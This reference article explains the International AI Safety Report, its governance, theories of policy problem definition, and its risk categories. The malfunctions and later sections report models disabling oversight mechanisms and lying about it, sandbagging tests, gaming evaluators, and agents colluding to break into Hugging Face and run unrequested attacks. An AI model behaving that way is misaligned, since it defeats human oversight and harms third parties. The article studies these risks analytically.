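# The International AI Safety Report and the definition of the AI risk problem

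## What the Report is and how it is made

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific assessments of general-purpose AI, the broad class of systems that includes chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each edition is an organised expert review of existing research, written for policymakers, and contains no new experiments or policy recommendations. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, has chaired every edition. The British government commissioned the series after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and about thirty governments nominate experts to comment on the drafts. Because so many governments are involved, the Report is an obvious source for a shared account of what is wrong with AI and what causes it, if governments ever adopt one.

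### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 Report

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the project to the Bletchley delegates on 2 November 2023. He had proposed a global expert panel on the state of AI science the week before. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he took the idea from how governments had set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research.

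The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) set out the terms the same day. Twenty-nine countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of "frontier AI" (the most advanced models). Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair it and promised to supply the secretariat. The writers were to summarise existing research, identify where more was needed, and publish before the next summit. The Report therefore began as a British commission that other governments endorsed without a treaty.

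The original plan was for two publications in 2024, one in the spring and one at the end of the year. The Interim Report appeared in May 2024, in time for the AI Seoul Summit, with 75 contributing experts. The full version came out a few weeks late, on 29 January 2025, just before the AI Action Summit in Paris, with 96 contributors (Bengio, 2025). By then the title had changed twice, from "State of the Science" to "International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI" and then to *International AI Safety Report*.

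Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview with the chair, recounts that the Report's writers came to think the field was moving too fast for one annual publication to keep up. They therefore issued two shorter Key Updates between editions. The first, on 15 October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second covered technical safeguards and risk management, and the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) dates it to 25 November.

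The 2026 Report, the second full edition, was published on 3 February 2026. In the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), Bengio's team at the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report presented it as material for the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted later that month. The Report is 220 pages long and covers evidence published before December 2025.

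No third edition or further Key Update was known as of early October 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with Maria Ressa, published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The panel is easy to confuse with the International AI Safety Report because Bengio has a leading role in both, but it is a separate UN body with a much wider brief that includes culture, education and child safety.

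The Report still has no permanent secretariat. In January 2025 the UK government (2025) told participating countries that it would keep providing the secretariat until they agreed on a suitable international replacement. A year later the secretariat was still in London and Montréal.

### Who does what

Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio, as chair, has final authority over the Report's scope, its choice of writers and its content, including the wording.

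For the 2026 Report, Yoshua Bengio worked with two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, three chapter leads, and twenty-eight other writers from universities, think tanks and specialist AI research groups. That makes a little over thirty writers. The "over 100" experts credited by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also include advisers and government nominees who comment on drafts.

The chair appoints established researchers as senior advisers to guide the writers and review the draft. The 24 advisers in 2026 included the well-known AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

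Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each participating country nominates one member, as do the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The nominees' backgrounds vary. For the 2025 Report, China nominated a scientist from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, France an official from its national AI coordination office, and Japan an executive of the Sony Group. The 2026 panel had members from 29 countries. The United States was not among them, although its nominee from the Department of Commerce had sat on the panel for the first two publications.

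Panel members, who are nominated by governments, comment on the text but do not approve it. The 2024 rules provide for at least two meetings per report, at which the chair and secretariat try to bring the members to agreement. If they fail, the chair decides, and a member who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. The Interim Report has a section headed "Differing views". According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership page, members are also committed to sharing and promoting the findings in their own countries.

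Officials wrote these rules for the first report and meant to revise them before any later one. The UK government page that hosts them, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), lists only one change since then, an updated list of panel members in July 2025. Bengio and colleagues don't mention a procedure for recording dissent in their outline of the 2026 process, so it is unclear whether the rule on dissent still applies.

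Drafts pass through two rounds of review. In the first, outside specialists read early versions of the parts they know about. In the second, the panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society organisations read a consolidated draft, and the writers adopt the suggestions they think appropriate. The second round has grown. For the Interim Report, the secretariat thanked five British organisations for their comments. The 2026 Report lists about thirty civil society bodies and eighteen companies.

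Those companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the leading developers comment on an assessment of their own products before it is published, but they have no power to change it. The list varies between editions. OpenAI is absent from the 2025 list, while Zhipu, a Chinese developer, appears in 2025 but not in 2026. Some of the civil society reviewers, though described as external, have ties to the writing team. The Centre for the Governance of AI, SaferAI, the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience all reviewed the 2026 draft as organisations, and each had a staff member among the writers. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it means that the reviewers and writers partly share a point of view.

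The secretariat handles the administration. Most of its staff work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025, and the rest at Mila, the Quebec research institute with which Bengio is affiliated. They recruit writers, convene the panel, collate its comments and coordinate the resulting edits. They also advise the chair on how to make the text suit government readers. The British state holds the copyright. Formally, none of this gives British officials a say over the findings, but it does keep them close to the drafting throughout.

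### Full discretion, no recommendations

The Report's writers work under two rules. The first gives them, under the chair's leadership, full discretion over the content. In his foreword to *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that the British government's agreement to the scientists' "complete independence" had been important to him. Each edition also carries a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. The writers' discretion is still limited, because governments chose the subject at Bletchley, and the statement of November 2023 already described a "narrowly defined scope".

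The second rule is that the Report makes no policy recommendations. This rule comes from the same statement, and the 2024 principles repeat it, adding that reports will be "neutral on policy issues". The Report can still assess possible measures, leaving policymakers to draw their own conclusions. One of the 2026 Report's three chapters covers risk management, and it describes what developers and regulators can do and how well it works. It finds, for instance, that tricking AI systems into producing harmful material has become harder, but that users still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

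Bengio keeps to the rule by giving his own views as a researcher and not as chair of the Report. When he told Transformer in an interview that an international agreement on AI was in the rational interest of the countries concerned, the interviewer noted this distinction.

### General-purpose AI

Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI as AI models and systems "capable of performing a wide variety of tasks across different contexts". This distinguishes it from software built for one function. Developers build these systems with deep learning. They feed very large amounts of text, images or other data through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections to improve the network's outputs. They then refine the trained model in further stages. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

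Besides chatbots, the class includes image and video generators, models that control robots, and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little human oversight. It also includes AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules. The 2026 Report counts such models, even though they seem to have a single function, because the test is how far people can adapt a model. Researchers can adapt these to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing new peptides.

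Under this definition, the Report does not cover a program that only scores loan applications, however unfairly it treats applicants. The Interim Report justified the restriction by how fast general-purpose systems had advanced, and the 2025 Report added that researchers had studied the risks of these systems less. Both reports concentrated on the most capable general-purpose systems. The 2026 Report narrowed the scope further to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

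### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes its aim as helping policymakers with a difficulty it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain new abilities quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence of how those abilities affect society. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed to risks in the meantime.

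Bengio faced a small version of this problem with the 2025 Report, whose text the writers finished on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3, which beat many human experts on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. It also did well on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had thought out of reach until shortly before. He added a note at the front telling readers that AI had advanced since the risk assessments were written. There was no public information about what o3 could do outside the tests, so he could neither confirm nor rule out major new risks.

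Several AI companies faced the same choice in 2025, with more at stake. Their tests neither showed that new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons nor ruled it out. The companies released the models with additional safeguards, a precaution that still let them sell the product.

Better testing would ease the dilemma, but Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so evidence about these models may be wrong as well as late.

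Which mistake in this dilemma is worse for a government depends on how bad the harm would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how fast the technology will move. Waiting is less risky if progress slows, but the contributors disagree about how likely that is. Bengio wrote in the Interim Report that some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely course, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely.

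The UN panel has since taken up one side of this dilemma. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that governments that wait until the science is settled may miss their chance to act. The article does not mention the other side, the danger of acting too early.

### Three categories of risk

All three editions group the risks of general-purpose AI into the same three categories. Malicious use is harm that someone deliberately causes with an AI system, such as fraud, a cyberattack or the development of a biological weapon. Malfunctions are harms from systems that fail or act in ways nobody intended. They range from invented facts in an answer to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose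 AI across society and the economy, such as job losses from automation. The EU's AI Act gives the term "systemic risk" a different meaning.

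## What it means to define a policy problem

Sorting a harm into one of the three categories doesn't tell a government what to do about it. The government also has to settle what caused the harm, who should answer for it and what sort of remedy would work. Policy researchers call the argument over these questions problem definition. Rochefort and Cobb, in *The Politics of Problem Definition* (1994), use the term for persistent conflict over where problems come from, what they signify and, given the answers, what solutions to look for. The term also covers the outcome of that conflict, which is an account of what is wrong, what causes it, who is responsible and what remedy fits. Weiss (1989), in *The powers of problem definition*, calls such an account a "package of ideas" and adds that parts of it, including the remedy, may be only implicit.

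Mark Imperial, who teaches policy analysis, lists in his *Lecture Notes* the dimensions that Rochefort and Cobb use to compare accounts of a problem. They include whether the problem is an emergency, whether it is new or familiar, whether it is growing, and whether people feel it in their own lives. They also include its causes (intended or accidental, simple or complex, with or without someone to blame) and whether an acceptable, affordable solution exists. Deborah Stone's theory of "causal stories" deals with intent in particular.

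Imperial's example is urban air pollution in the United States. Legislators treated it as an environmental problem, and the Clean Air Act imposed technology controls on cars and other sources of emissions. If they had treated it as a transport or energy problem, they might have used transport planning, rules on where industry could build, and incentives for energy efficiency.

### One fraud, three problems

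Suppose a man gets a phone call in his daughter's voice. The caller says she has been in a car accident and needs money at once, so he transfers £6,000 to the account she reads out. The caller is a stranger who cloned the voice from a short video the daughter had posted online. These facts are undisputed, but they support at least three definitions of the problem.

The police would see a crime caused by a person who set out to deceive. The remedy is to catch and punish him, which may take more investigators and better cooperation with foreign police. In this view, the cloning software is a tool, like the telephone.

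A consumer regulator might see a defective product. The company that sells the cloning service let a customer copy a voice without checking that the voice's owner had agreed. The company meant no harm, but its design made the fraud easy, and there will always be other people willing to commit it. The remedy is to require consent checks, or an inaudible watermark that lets software recognise synthetic speech, and to make companies liable if they leave these out.

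A financial regulator might see a failure of the payment system, because the money went within seconds to an account the father had never paid before and his bank didn't question the transfer. The regulator could then delay large first payments to a new account or require banks to reimburse victims. Either measure would help just as much against a talented human impressionist, so AI is hardly part of the problem when it is defined this way.

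A government that adopted all three remedies would still have to decide which ministry leads and who pays. *How Citizens Think about National Issues*, a study of American public opinion, separates responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it. The bank in this example didn't cause the fraud, but a reimbursement rule would make it responsible for treating the loss.

The voice-cloning case is invented, but alcohol policy offers a real parallel. An expert panel of the US National Academies described several ways to read the evidence on drinking. If the amount people drink is the main cause of harm, policy should ration access. If the cause is aggressive marketing and the settings in which people drink, policy should remove the profit from sales or control when and where people drink. If a few reckless or vulnerable drinkers cause most of the trouble, policy should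 concentrate on them.

### Agendas, frames and owners

Problem definition is easy to confuse with agenda-setting, the process by which an issue gets a government's attention. The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of agenda-setting. *Problematizations in health policy* (Bacchi, 2016) summarises his view that a "condition" becomes a problem when someone decides to do something about it. Kingdon describes three streams, of problems, policy proposals and politics, which develop independently. Proposals generally exist before a suitable problem arises, and skilled advocates join the two when a window of opportunity opens.

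A series of newspaper stories could put voice cloning on the agenda before anyone had decided whether the police, the software companies or the banks should deal with it. The Bletchley summit drew many governments' attention to frontier AI at once, but that doesn't show that they agreed on what was wrong with it. Carol Bacchi, a political theorist at the University of Adelaide, complains that researchers who borrow from Kingdon tend to treat attention as the goal and neglect how people conceive of the problem once it is on the agenda.

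Framing is hard to separate from definition, and many writers don't try. Bacchi traces the word's use in policy studies to Martin Rein and Donald Schön, who used it to mean turning worries about a troubling situation into orderly problems. A workable distinction is that a speaker frames a problem by choosing words and emphasis, while a definition is an account of the problem that other people may or may not come to share.

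*Raising complex public health challenges on local government agendas*, a Norwegian case study, shows how framing can help win support for addressing a problem. It concerns young people who are not in education, employment or training. Describing their situation as a demographic and workforce challenge for the whole community appeared crucial in bringing local businesses into the effort, and it helped move the issue from low to high politics. The frame worked as a "coalition magnet", an idea that draws different groups towards a common understanding.

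The idea of ownership comes from *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), the sociologist Joseph Gusfield's study of drink-driving. A group owns a public problem when it has the power to define it for everyone else. According to *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research*, an appreciative review of the book, Gusfield found that researchers and policymakers blamed car accidents on the moral failings of the individual motorist, the "killer drunk", and paid little attention to social institutions or physical environments. The campaign group MADD (Mothers Against Drunk Driving), according to The Communication Initiative, then established drink-driving as a major social problem in the early 1980s.

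Experts own a policy problem only if other people defer to their account of it. Bengio's writers could therefore control the Report's text without owning the problem, since governments decide for themselves what to do with the Report.

### Bacchi's objection

Most of these theories assume that a problem exists first and that policy responds to it. Bacchi argues instead that policies produce problems as problems of a particular kind. In her example, a training programme meant to get more women into positions of influence represents the problem as women's lack of training, whether or not anyone has argued for that diagnosis. Her method, "What's the Problem Represented to be?", starts from a proposal and works back to the problem it implies, then examines the assumptions behind it and its effects. Bacchi (2022) dates the approach to her 1999 book *Women, Policy and Politics* and describes several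 changes since, including a step that requires analysts to examine their own assumptions.

The objection is about what kind of problem the loss in the example becomes, and people who raise it can still accept that the man lost his money. If the government responds only by funding fraud detectives, it has in practice defined the problem as a crime, whatever its ministers say about unsafe AI.

Critics of AI policy make similar arguments. *Regulating AI* (2026), an analysis of policy reports from US states, found that the reports often presented AI as unavoidable, leaving government only to reduce the risks. They reduced the problem of algorithmic bias to requiring risk assessments of models and passed over how to define bias. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues more broadly that risk-based regulation treats risks as attributes of particular systems, as if regulators could list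 the harms and then mitigate them in a linear way.

The Report makes no recommendations, so a reader using Bacchi's method has less to start from, but its scope still implies that the technology's arrival is largely a given, because it covers risks and ways to manage them. A government that wanted to know whether the benefits justified deployment at all would have commissioned a different document.

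Taken strictly, Bacchi's view makes it awkward to say that a government has solved the wrong problem, which policy analysts call a type III error. She would ask instead what the policy leaves out and what effects it has. But one can use her method without accepting her whole theory. A declaration may repeat the Report's vocabulary in its preamble while the budget implies a different problem, and the budget is then better evidence of how the government defines the problem.

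### Shared words without a shared account

Governments can also cooperate for years without agreeing on a definition. Star and Griesemer's *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989) uses the early history of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, to explain how this happens. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence for theories about how the environment limits where species live. Its founder and patron, Annie Alexander, wanted to preserve a record of Californian wildlife and cared little about the theory. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions, and trappers wanted to be paid.

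The state of California helped hold this group together. The amateurs' and conservationists' maps of it showed campsites, trails and places to collect, while the biologists' maps had the same outline but showed abstract ecological zones. Star and Griesemer call this a boundary object, something "plastic enough" for each group to adapt to its own needs, yet "robust enough" for all of them to recognise as the same thing. Its meaning is loose in common use and much more specific within each group. Star and Griesemer conclude from the museum that people don't need consensus to work together.

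They list four types of boundary object but say the list isn't exhaustive. California was an example of "coincident boundaries", which have the same outline but different contents. Repositories, such as libraries, let each user borrow what suits them without negotiating over purposes. Ideal types, such as the concept of a species, are useful because they are somewhat vague. Standardised forms let people in different places record the same information in the same way.

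The Report could easily serve as a repository, from which a government worried about biological weapons and another worried about jobs can each take the pages they need and still praise the whole. "Systemic risk" may be closer to coincident boundaries, since EU law and the Report both use the term but use it to cover different things.

Grinnell required collectors to record the habitat and time of each capture in a standard notebook, so biologists could use their specimens whatever the collectors believed about evolution. Summit diplomacy has no obvious equivalent, and two governments can sign the same sentence on AI safety but have different ideas of what they have agreed to. Weiss saw the same problem in domestic politics, where coalitions adopt a common language to get a policy passed and the consensus later breaks down as circumstances change.

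### The argument under test

The case for thinking that the Report could fix the definition of the AI problem, making one account the common starting point of many governments, rests on four premises:

1. Governments facing technical uncertainty look to experts.
2. The experts offer one shared account.
3. Governments write that account into their texts.
4. Those texts constrain what later governments and summits do.

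Peter Haas's theory of epistemic communities starts from the claim that uncertain governments turn to experts. Commissioning a report isn't enough to confirm this claim, because governments also consult experts to justify what they already intend to do. *Policy Problems*, an encyclopedia article, notes that in Kingdon's framework advocates use problems to validate ready-made solutions. The claim would not hold for AI if governments had settled their account of it before the scientists reported, or had taken that account mainly from companies or from a shock. Kingdon wrote about "focusing events", which suddenly push everything else off the agenda. Birkland, who has long studied these events, once held that they lead people to learn more about the underlying problem, but he now regards that view as incomplete. A disaster might therefore draw ministers' attention to AI and still leave them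 needing someone to explain it.

The Report's contributors can share an account of the problem while differing over the pace of AI progress, as long as they agree on what causes the harms and who can prevent them. The premise would be refuted if they disagreed on either of these points, or if the Report listed risks without connecting them to causes and responsibilities. The ban on recommendations makes the second a real possibility, since a definition in Weiss's sense includes at least an implicit theory of the remedy. The chapter on risk management may supply that theory by concentrating on what developers and regulators can do.

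*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three rival accounts from outside the Report that it considers dominant in AI policy debates: one centred on existential risk, one from people who want to accelerate AI, and one from critical scholars. It picks a representative text for each, including the investor Marc Andreessen's "techno-optimist" manifesto. If governments regard more than one of these camps as expert, they have no single expert account to adopt.

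The argument's premise that governments write the experts' account into official texts is the easiest part to check. It would be false if declarations, laws and strategies used other categories, or used the Report's words with different meanings. If an official phrase is older than the Report, the scientists may have borrowed it from governments.

The hardest premise to establish is that such texts constrain anyone later. *Policy Problems* describes theories of policy feedback, which hold that existing policies shape how people formulate the next problem, usually as one of changing the policies already in place. The premise would fail if a new government or summit host could drop the earlier account without difficulty. Continued use of the same words would be weak evidence for the premise, because a host might keep them for convenience. Better evidence would be a successor who wanted to abandon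 the account and had to argue against it, amend a law or close an institution to do so.

Weiss illustrates this constraint with US policy on government paperwork. From the 1930s to 1974, the dominant view in Washington was that officials needed information to govern well, and that the main problem was agencies asking for the same facts twice. The Federal Reports Act of 1942 therefore gave the Bureau of the Budget power to review most agencies' forms, and the bureau approved nearly all of them. This definition lasted through Democratic and Republican administrations. After 1974 a rival definition replaced it, in which bureaucrats asked for too much information because other people bore the burden of supplying it. The remedy became a cap on the burden each agency could impose, and in 1980 Congress repealed the 1942 act and wrote the new definition into law.

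### A four-step scale

The following scale is this reference's own device for recording how far a government or summit text has taken up the Report's definition:

1. The text cites the Report.
2. It uses the Report's terms in the Report's sense.
3. It attaches duties, money or mandates to them.
4. The usage survives a change of host or government.

Citing the Report is weak evidence that a policymaker accepts its definition of the problem. A minister can welcome it in a speech and go on to describe AI purely as an economic opportunity. Using the Report's terms in its own sense is a stronger sign, which can be checked by comparing definitions, because parties can seem to agree on a boundary object while each means something different by it.

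Duties, money and mandates show which problem a government is prepared to act on, and Bacchi's method would direct a reader to them. They can still fail in practice. Weiss reports that when President Ford ordered agencies in 1976 to cut the number of their forms by a tenth, they often complied by stapling several short forms into one long one. An AI law that requires companies to assess "loss of control" would reach the third step even if the companies filed empty paperwork, because the step measures commitment, not whether the commitment works.

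The old paperwork definition would easily reach the fourth step, yet it still collapsed. AI summits have existed only since 2023, so no definition can yet have survived there for more than a few years and a handful of changes of host or government. The scale also measures use rather than influence. A government might cite the Report but fund research on loss of control because its own officials had worried about it for years. The citation would then be weak evidence of where the idea came from.

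## Malicious use and malfunctions: sorting harm by intent

The International AI Safety Report defines malicious use and malfunctions by intent. Malicious use requires someone who means to do harm. The glossary of the 2026 Report describes a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended, leading to harmful or incorrect outputs or to disruption.

The risk chapter opens with a different definition, in which malfunctions include systems that "behave in unexpected and harmful ways". The two definitions don't quite match because a system can do exactly what its developer built it to do and still cause harm that the developer didn't expect. Bengio and colleagues write that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and that including a risk doesn't imply that it is likely or severe. They list four risks under malicious use and two under malfunctions.

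### Malicious use

Criminals use AI-generated text, audio, images and video for fraud, blackmail, defamation and sexual abuse. The most direct evidence about victims comes from a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Other figures in the Report are less informative about the amount of harm. One study estimated that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, and in another, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Neither figure measures how many deepfakes exist or how often anyone attempts fraud with a cloned voice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that there is limited systematic data on how common or severe these crimes are. Most of the evidence comes from databases of reported incidents, and some victims are too embarrassed to report.

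The Report defines manipulation as changing what people believe or do without their full awareness. In the largest experiment it cites, with 76,977 participants, conversations with AI systems about policy issues shifted people's stated agreement by 12 percentage points. A separate study of 25,982 people found a shift of 9 points for messages written by AI and 8 for those written by humans. There is much less evidence from outside the laboratory. AI-generated material makes up only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media, and distributing a message often costs more than writing it.

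The Report's main comparison, that AI systems are at least as persuasive as non-experts, is already out of date. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donations were real money, so the result also weakens the objection that such experiments measure only what people say they believe. The cost of reaching an audience remains an obstacle.

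There is good evidence that attackers have used AI in real cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues cite a November 2025 report by an AI developer about an intrusion in which the attacker automated 80–90% of the work and people stepped in only at critical decisions. In a competition organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted in real software. Abilities were still uneven, since another system placed in the top 3% of a contest for high-school students but failed to solve a single challenge in a professional one.

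Nobody knows how far AI has increased the number or severity of attacks, because a rise in recorded incidents may reflect better detection, and AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws. Bengio told Transformer that the ability of language models to help hackers had grown far faster than the ability to detect and block it. The Report said that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish by itself, but then in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no human attacker directing them.

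Researchers have measured AI systems' knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons far better than the danger the systems pose. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. A more important measure is "uplift", the difference that access to an AI system makes to what people can actually do. Earlier uplift studies found little or no effect, but a more recent one found that a system without safeguards gave substantial help, compared with internet access alone, on tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon.

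Those stand-ins are a weakness, but researchers who tested the real thing could break national security laws or weapons treaties. Experts also disagree about how far the need for equipment, regulated materials and practical skill would still stop a novice. In 2025, the companies said they couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) goes further, saying that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although the company judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for novel weapons. Because that claim is about well-resourced attackers, it doesn't settle the question about novices.

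### Malfunctions

Reliability problems include invented facts, faulty code, bad advice and mistakes by AI agents. Bengio and colleagues list legal briefs that cited nonexistent precedents and a chatbot that described a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Many kinds of failure have become rarer since the 2025 Report, but no combination of methods yet makes the systems reliable enough for critical uses. The evidence is weakest for agents. Researchers have no standard way to test them, and in early 2026 had little evidence of groups of agents colluding or failing together in deployed systems.

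Loss of control is a much more severe possibility. According to Bengio and colleagues, it would require AI systems to have the ability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity.

The usual explanation for such a propensity is misalignment, in which a system acquires goals that conflict with what people intended. This can happen because the goal set in training is a poor substitute for the real one. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, but not better at answering correctly. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

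Most of the evidence on loss of control comes from laboratory studies. In one, researchers gave models a goal and told them to pursue it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements when questioned about it. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. The settings were artificial, and the models typically failed in basic ways or revealed what they were doing. Experts still disagree widely about the risk. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch them in time.

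The 2026 Report judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, partly because agents lost track of long tasks. That argument is weaker now. The Report noted that the length of task agents could complete had doubled every seven months since 2019. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In May 2026 it estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, the limit of what METR's test can measure reliably. Evading everyone who is trying to shut a system down would still require much more than the ability to finish a long programming task.

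### Where the split came from

By 2019, analysts commonly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, found the division useful but too narrow, because both categories focus on the last step before the harm. People worried about misuse ask how to change a malicious person's motives or access to the technology, while those worried about accidents ask how to make an engineer more careful or competent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective for cases where changing one person's behaviour would do little to reduce the risk, because competition or other incentives push everyone towards it. They compared this to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche, as well as what set it off.

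Their example was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash a simple technical accident. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. But engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared sudden stops would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but so might different incentives or a regulator with the power to change them.

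The British government used the narrower pair, misuse and loss of control, as the two areas of focus when it prepared the Bletchley summit. Its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit*, said that this focus wasn't meant to minimise wider risks to society. The declaration that delegates agreed, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), pairs "intentional misuse" with "unintended issues of control" and warns of serious harm that might be "either deliberate or unintentional". Delegates had therefore agreed a text that distinguished harms by intent before Bengio's team had written any of its report.

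The UK government's discussion paper *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (October 2023) came even closer to the Report's scheme, covering misuse, loss of control and harms to society. According to the law firm Wiggin's *UK Department of Science, Innovation & Technology publishes papers on frontier AI*, misuse included biological and chemical weapons, disinformation and deepfakes, while societal harms included job losses and bias. The paper's review panel included Bengio, as well as Arvind Narayanan and John McDermid, who became senior advisers to the 2026 Report. Scientists and officials therefore developed this vocabulary together, which makes it hard to say who borrowed from whom, and a government that writes about "misuse" and "loss of control" may have taken the words from Bletchley.

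The Report's distinctive step was to place loss of control under the broader heading of malfunctions, next to invented facts and faulty code. The 2023 paper had called it "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", as quoted in the forum post *UK government publishes frontier AI capabilities and risks*. The Report's grouping presents loss of control as an extreme case of a familiar problem, a product that doesn't do what its maker wants. That may help officials who are used to product safety, but it also lets a government say it is working on malfunctions when it has considered only chatbots that give wrong answers.

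### Who gets the blame

The political scientist Deborah Stone devised a scheme that shows how such categories assign responsibility. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, an essay first published in 1989, Stone (2022) sorts harms by whether the action behind them was purposeful or unguided and whether anyone intended the result. These two distinctions produce four kinds of causal story, illustrated here with examples from AI.

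| | Intended result | Unintended result |
|---|---|---|
| **Purposeful action** | Intentional: a fraudster clones a voice to steal money | Inadvertent: a company releases a model with a flaw that it failed to find |
| **Unguided action** | Mechanical: a program keeps sending fraudulent messages as its owner planned | Accidental: lightning disables the computers that run a hospital's AI system |

Calling a harm intentional blames someone for it in a way that calling it an accident does not. Victims therefore try to show that an apparent accident was somebody's doing, and the people they accuse reply that they couldn't have known.

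Harm from malicious use can be explained by the attacker's intentions, or mechanically, as a machine carrying out the attacker's plan. In both explanations, the attacker is to blame and the developer only supplied a tool. Yet prevention is left largely to the developer. Many of the measures that the International AI Safety Report discusses are tasks for developers, such as refusing harmful requests and closing attackers' accounts.

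Malfunctions are harder to place. A company trained the model, decided that its tests were good enough and released it. Those were purposeful actions with an unintended result, so in Stone's terms the story is inadvertent and the company can be blamed for carelessness, even though the word "malfunction" suggests an accident, a machine going wrong by itself. The Report emphasises how hard it is to predict a model's behaviour, which supports either reading. A developer can cite this as an excuse, and a critic can answer that anyone who sells an unpredictable product accepts the risk.

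Systemic risks are also mostly unintended, but they arise from the choices of so many developers, employers and users that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

Loss of control is hard to classify under this scheme because Stone wrote about human purposes. A misaligned system might conceal its actions to reach a goal that no person gave it. No human would be guiding the system at that moment, which suggests an accident, but people would have decided to train and deploy it, which would again make the story inadvertent.

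### Cases that fit badly

The Hugging Face break-in looks like a cyberattack, which the Report files under malicious use, but nobody used the agents maliciously; OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

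It is reasonable to call this incident a malfunction, since the agents didn't behave as their developer intended, but the kind of malfunction is less clear. The Report's pages on reliability mostly cover errors, whereas these agents were alarmingly competent. Its pages on loss of control discuss models that exploit loopholes in their tests, but the incident falls short of the Report's definition because OpenAI could still act to contain the agents. The agents showed the behaviour that worries people about loss of control, but the harm was much smaller and recoverable.

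The behaviour also does not seem to be limited to one test. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports on simulations that the UK AI Security Institute ran with a pre-release OpenAI model whose cyber safeguards were switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the task, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model.

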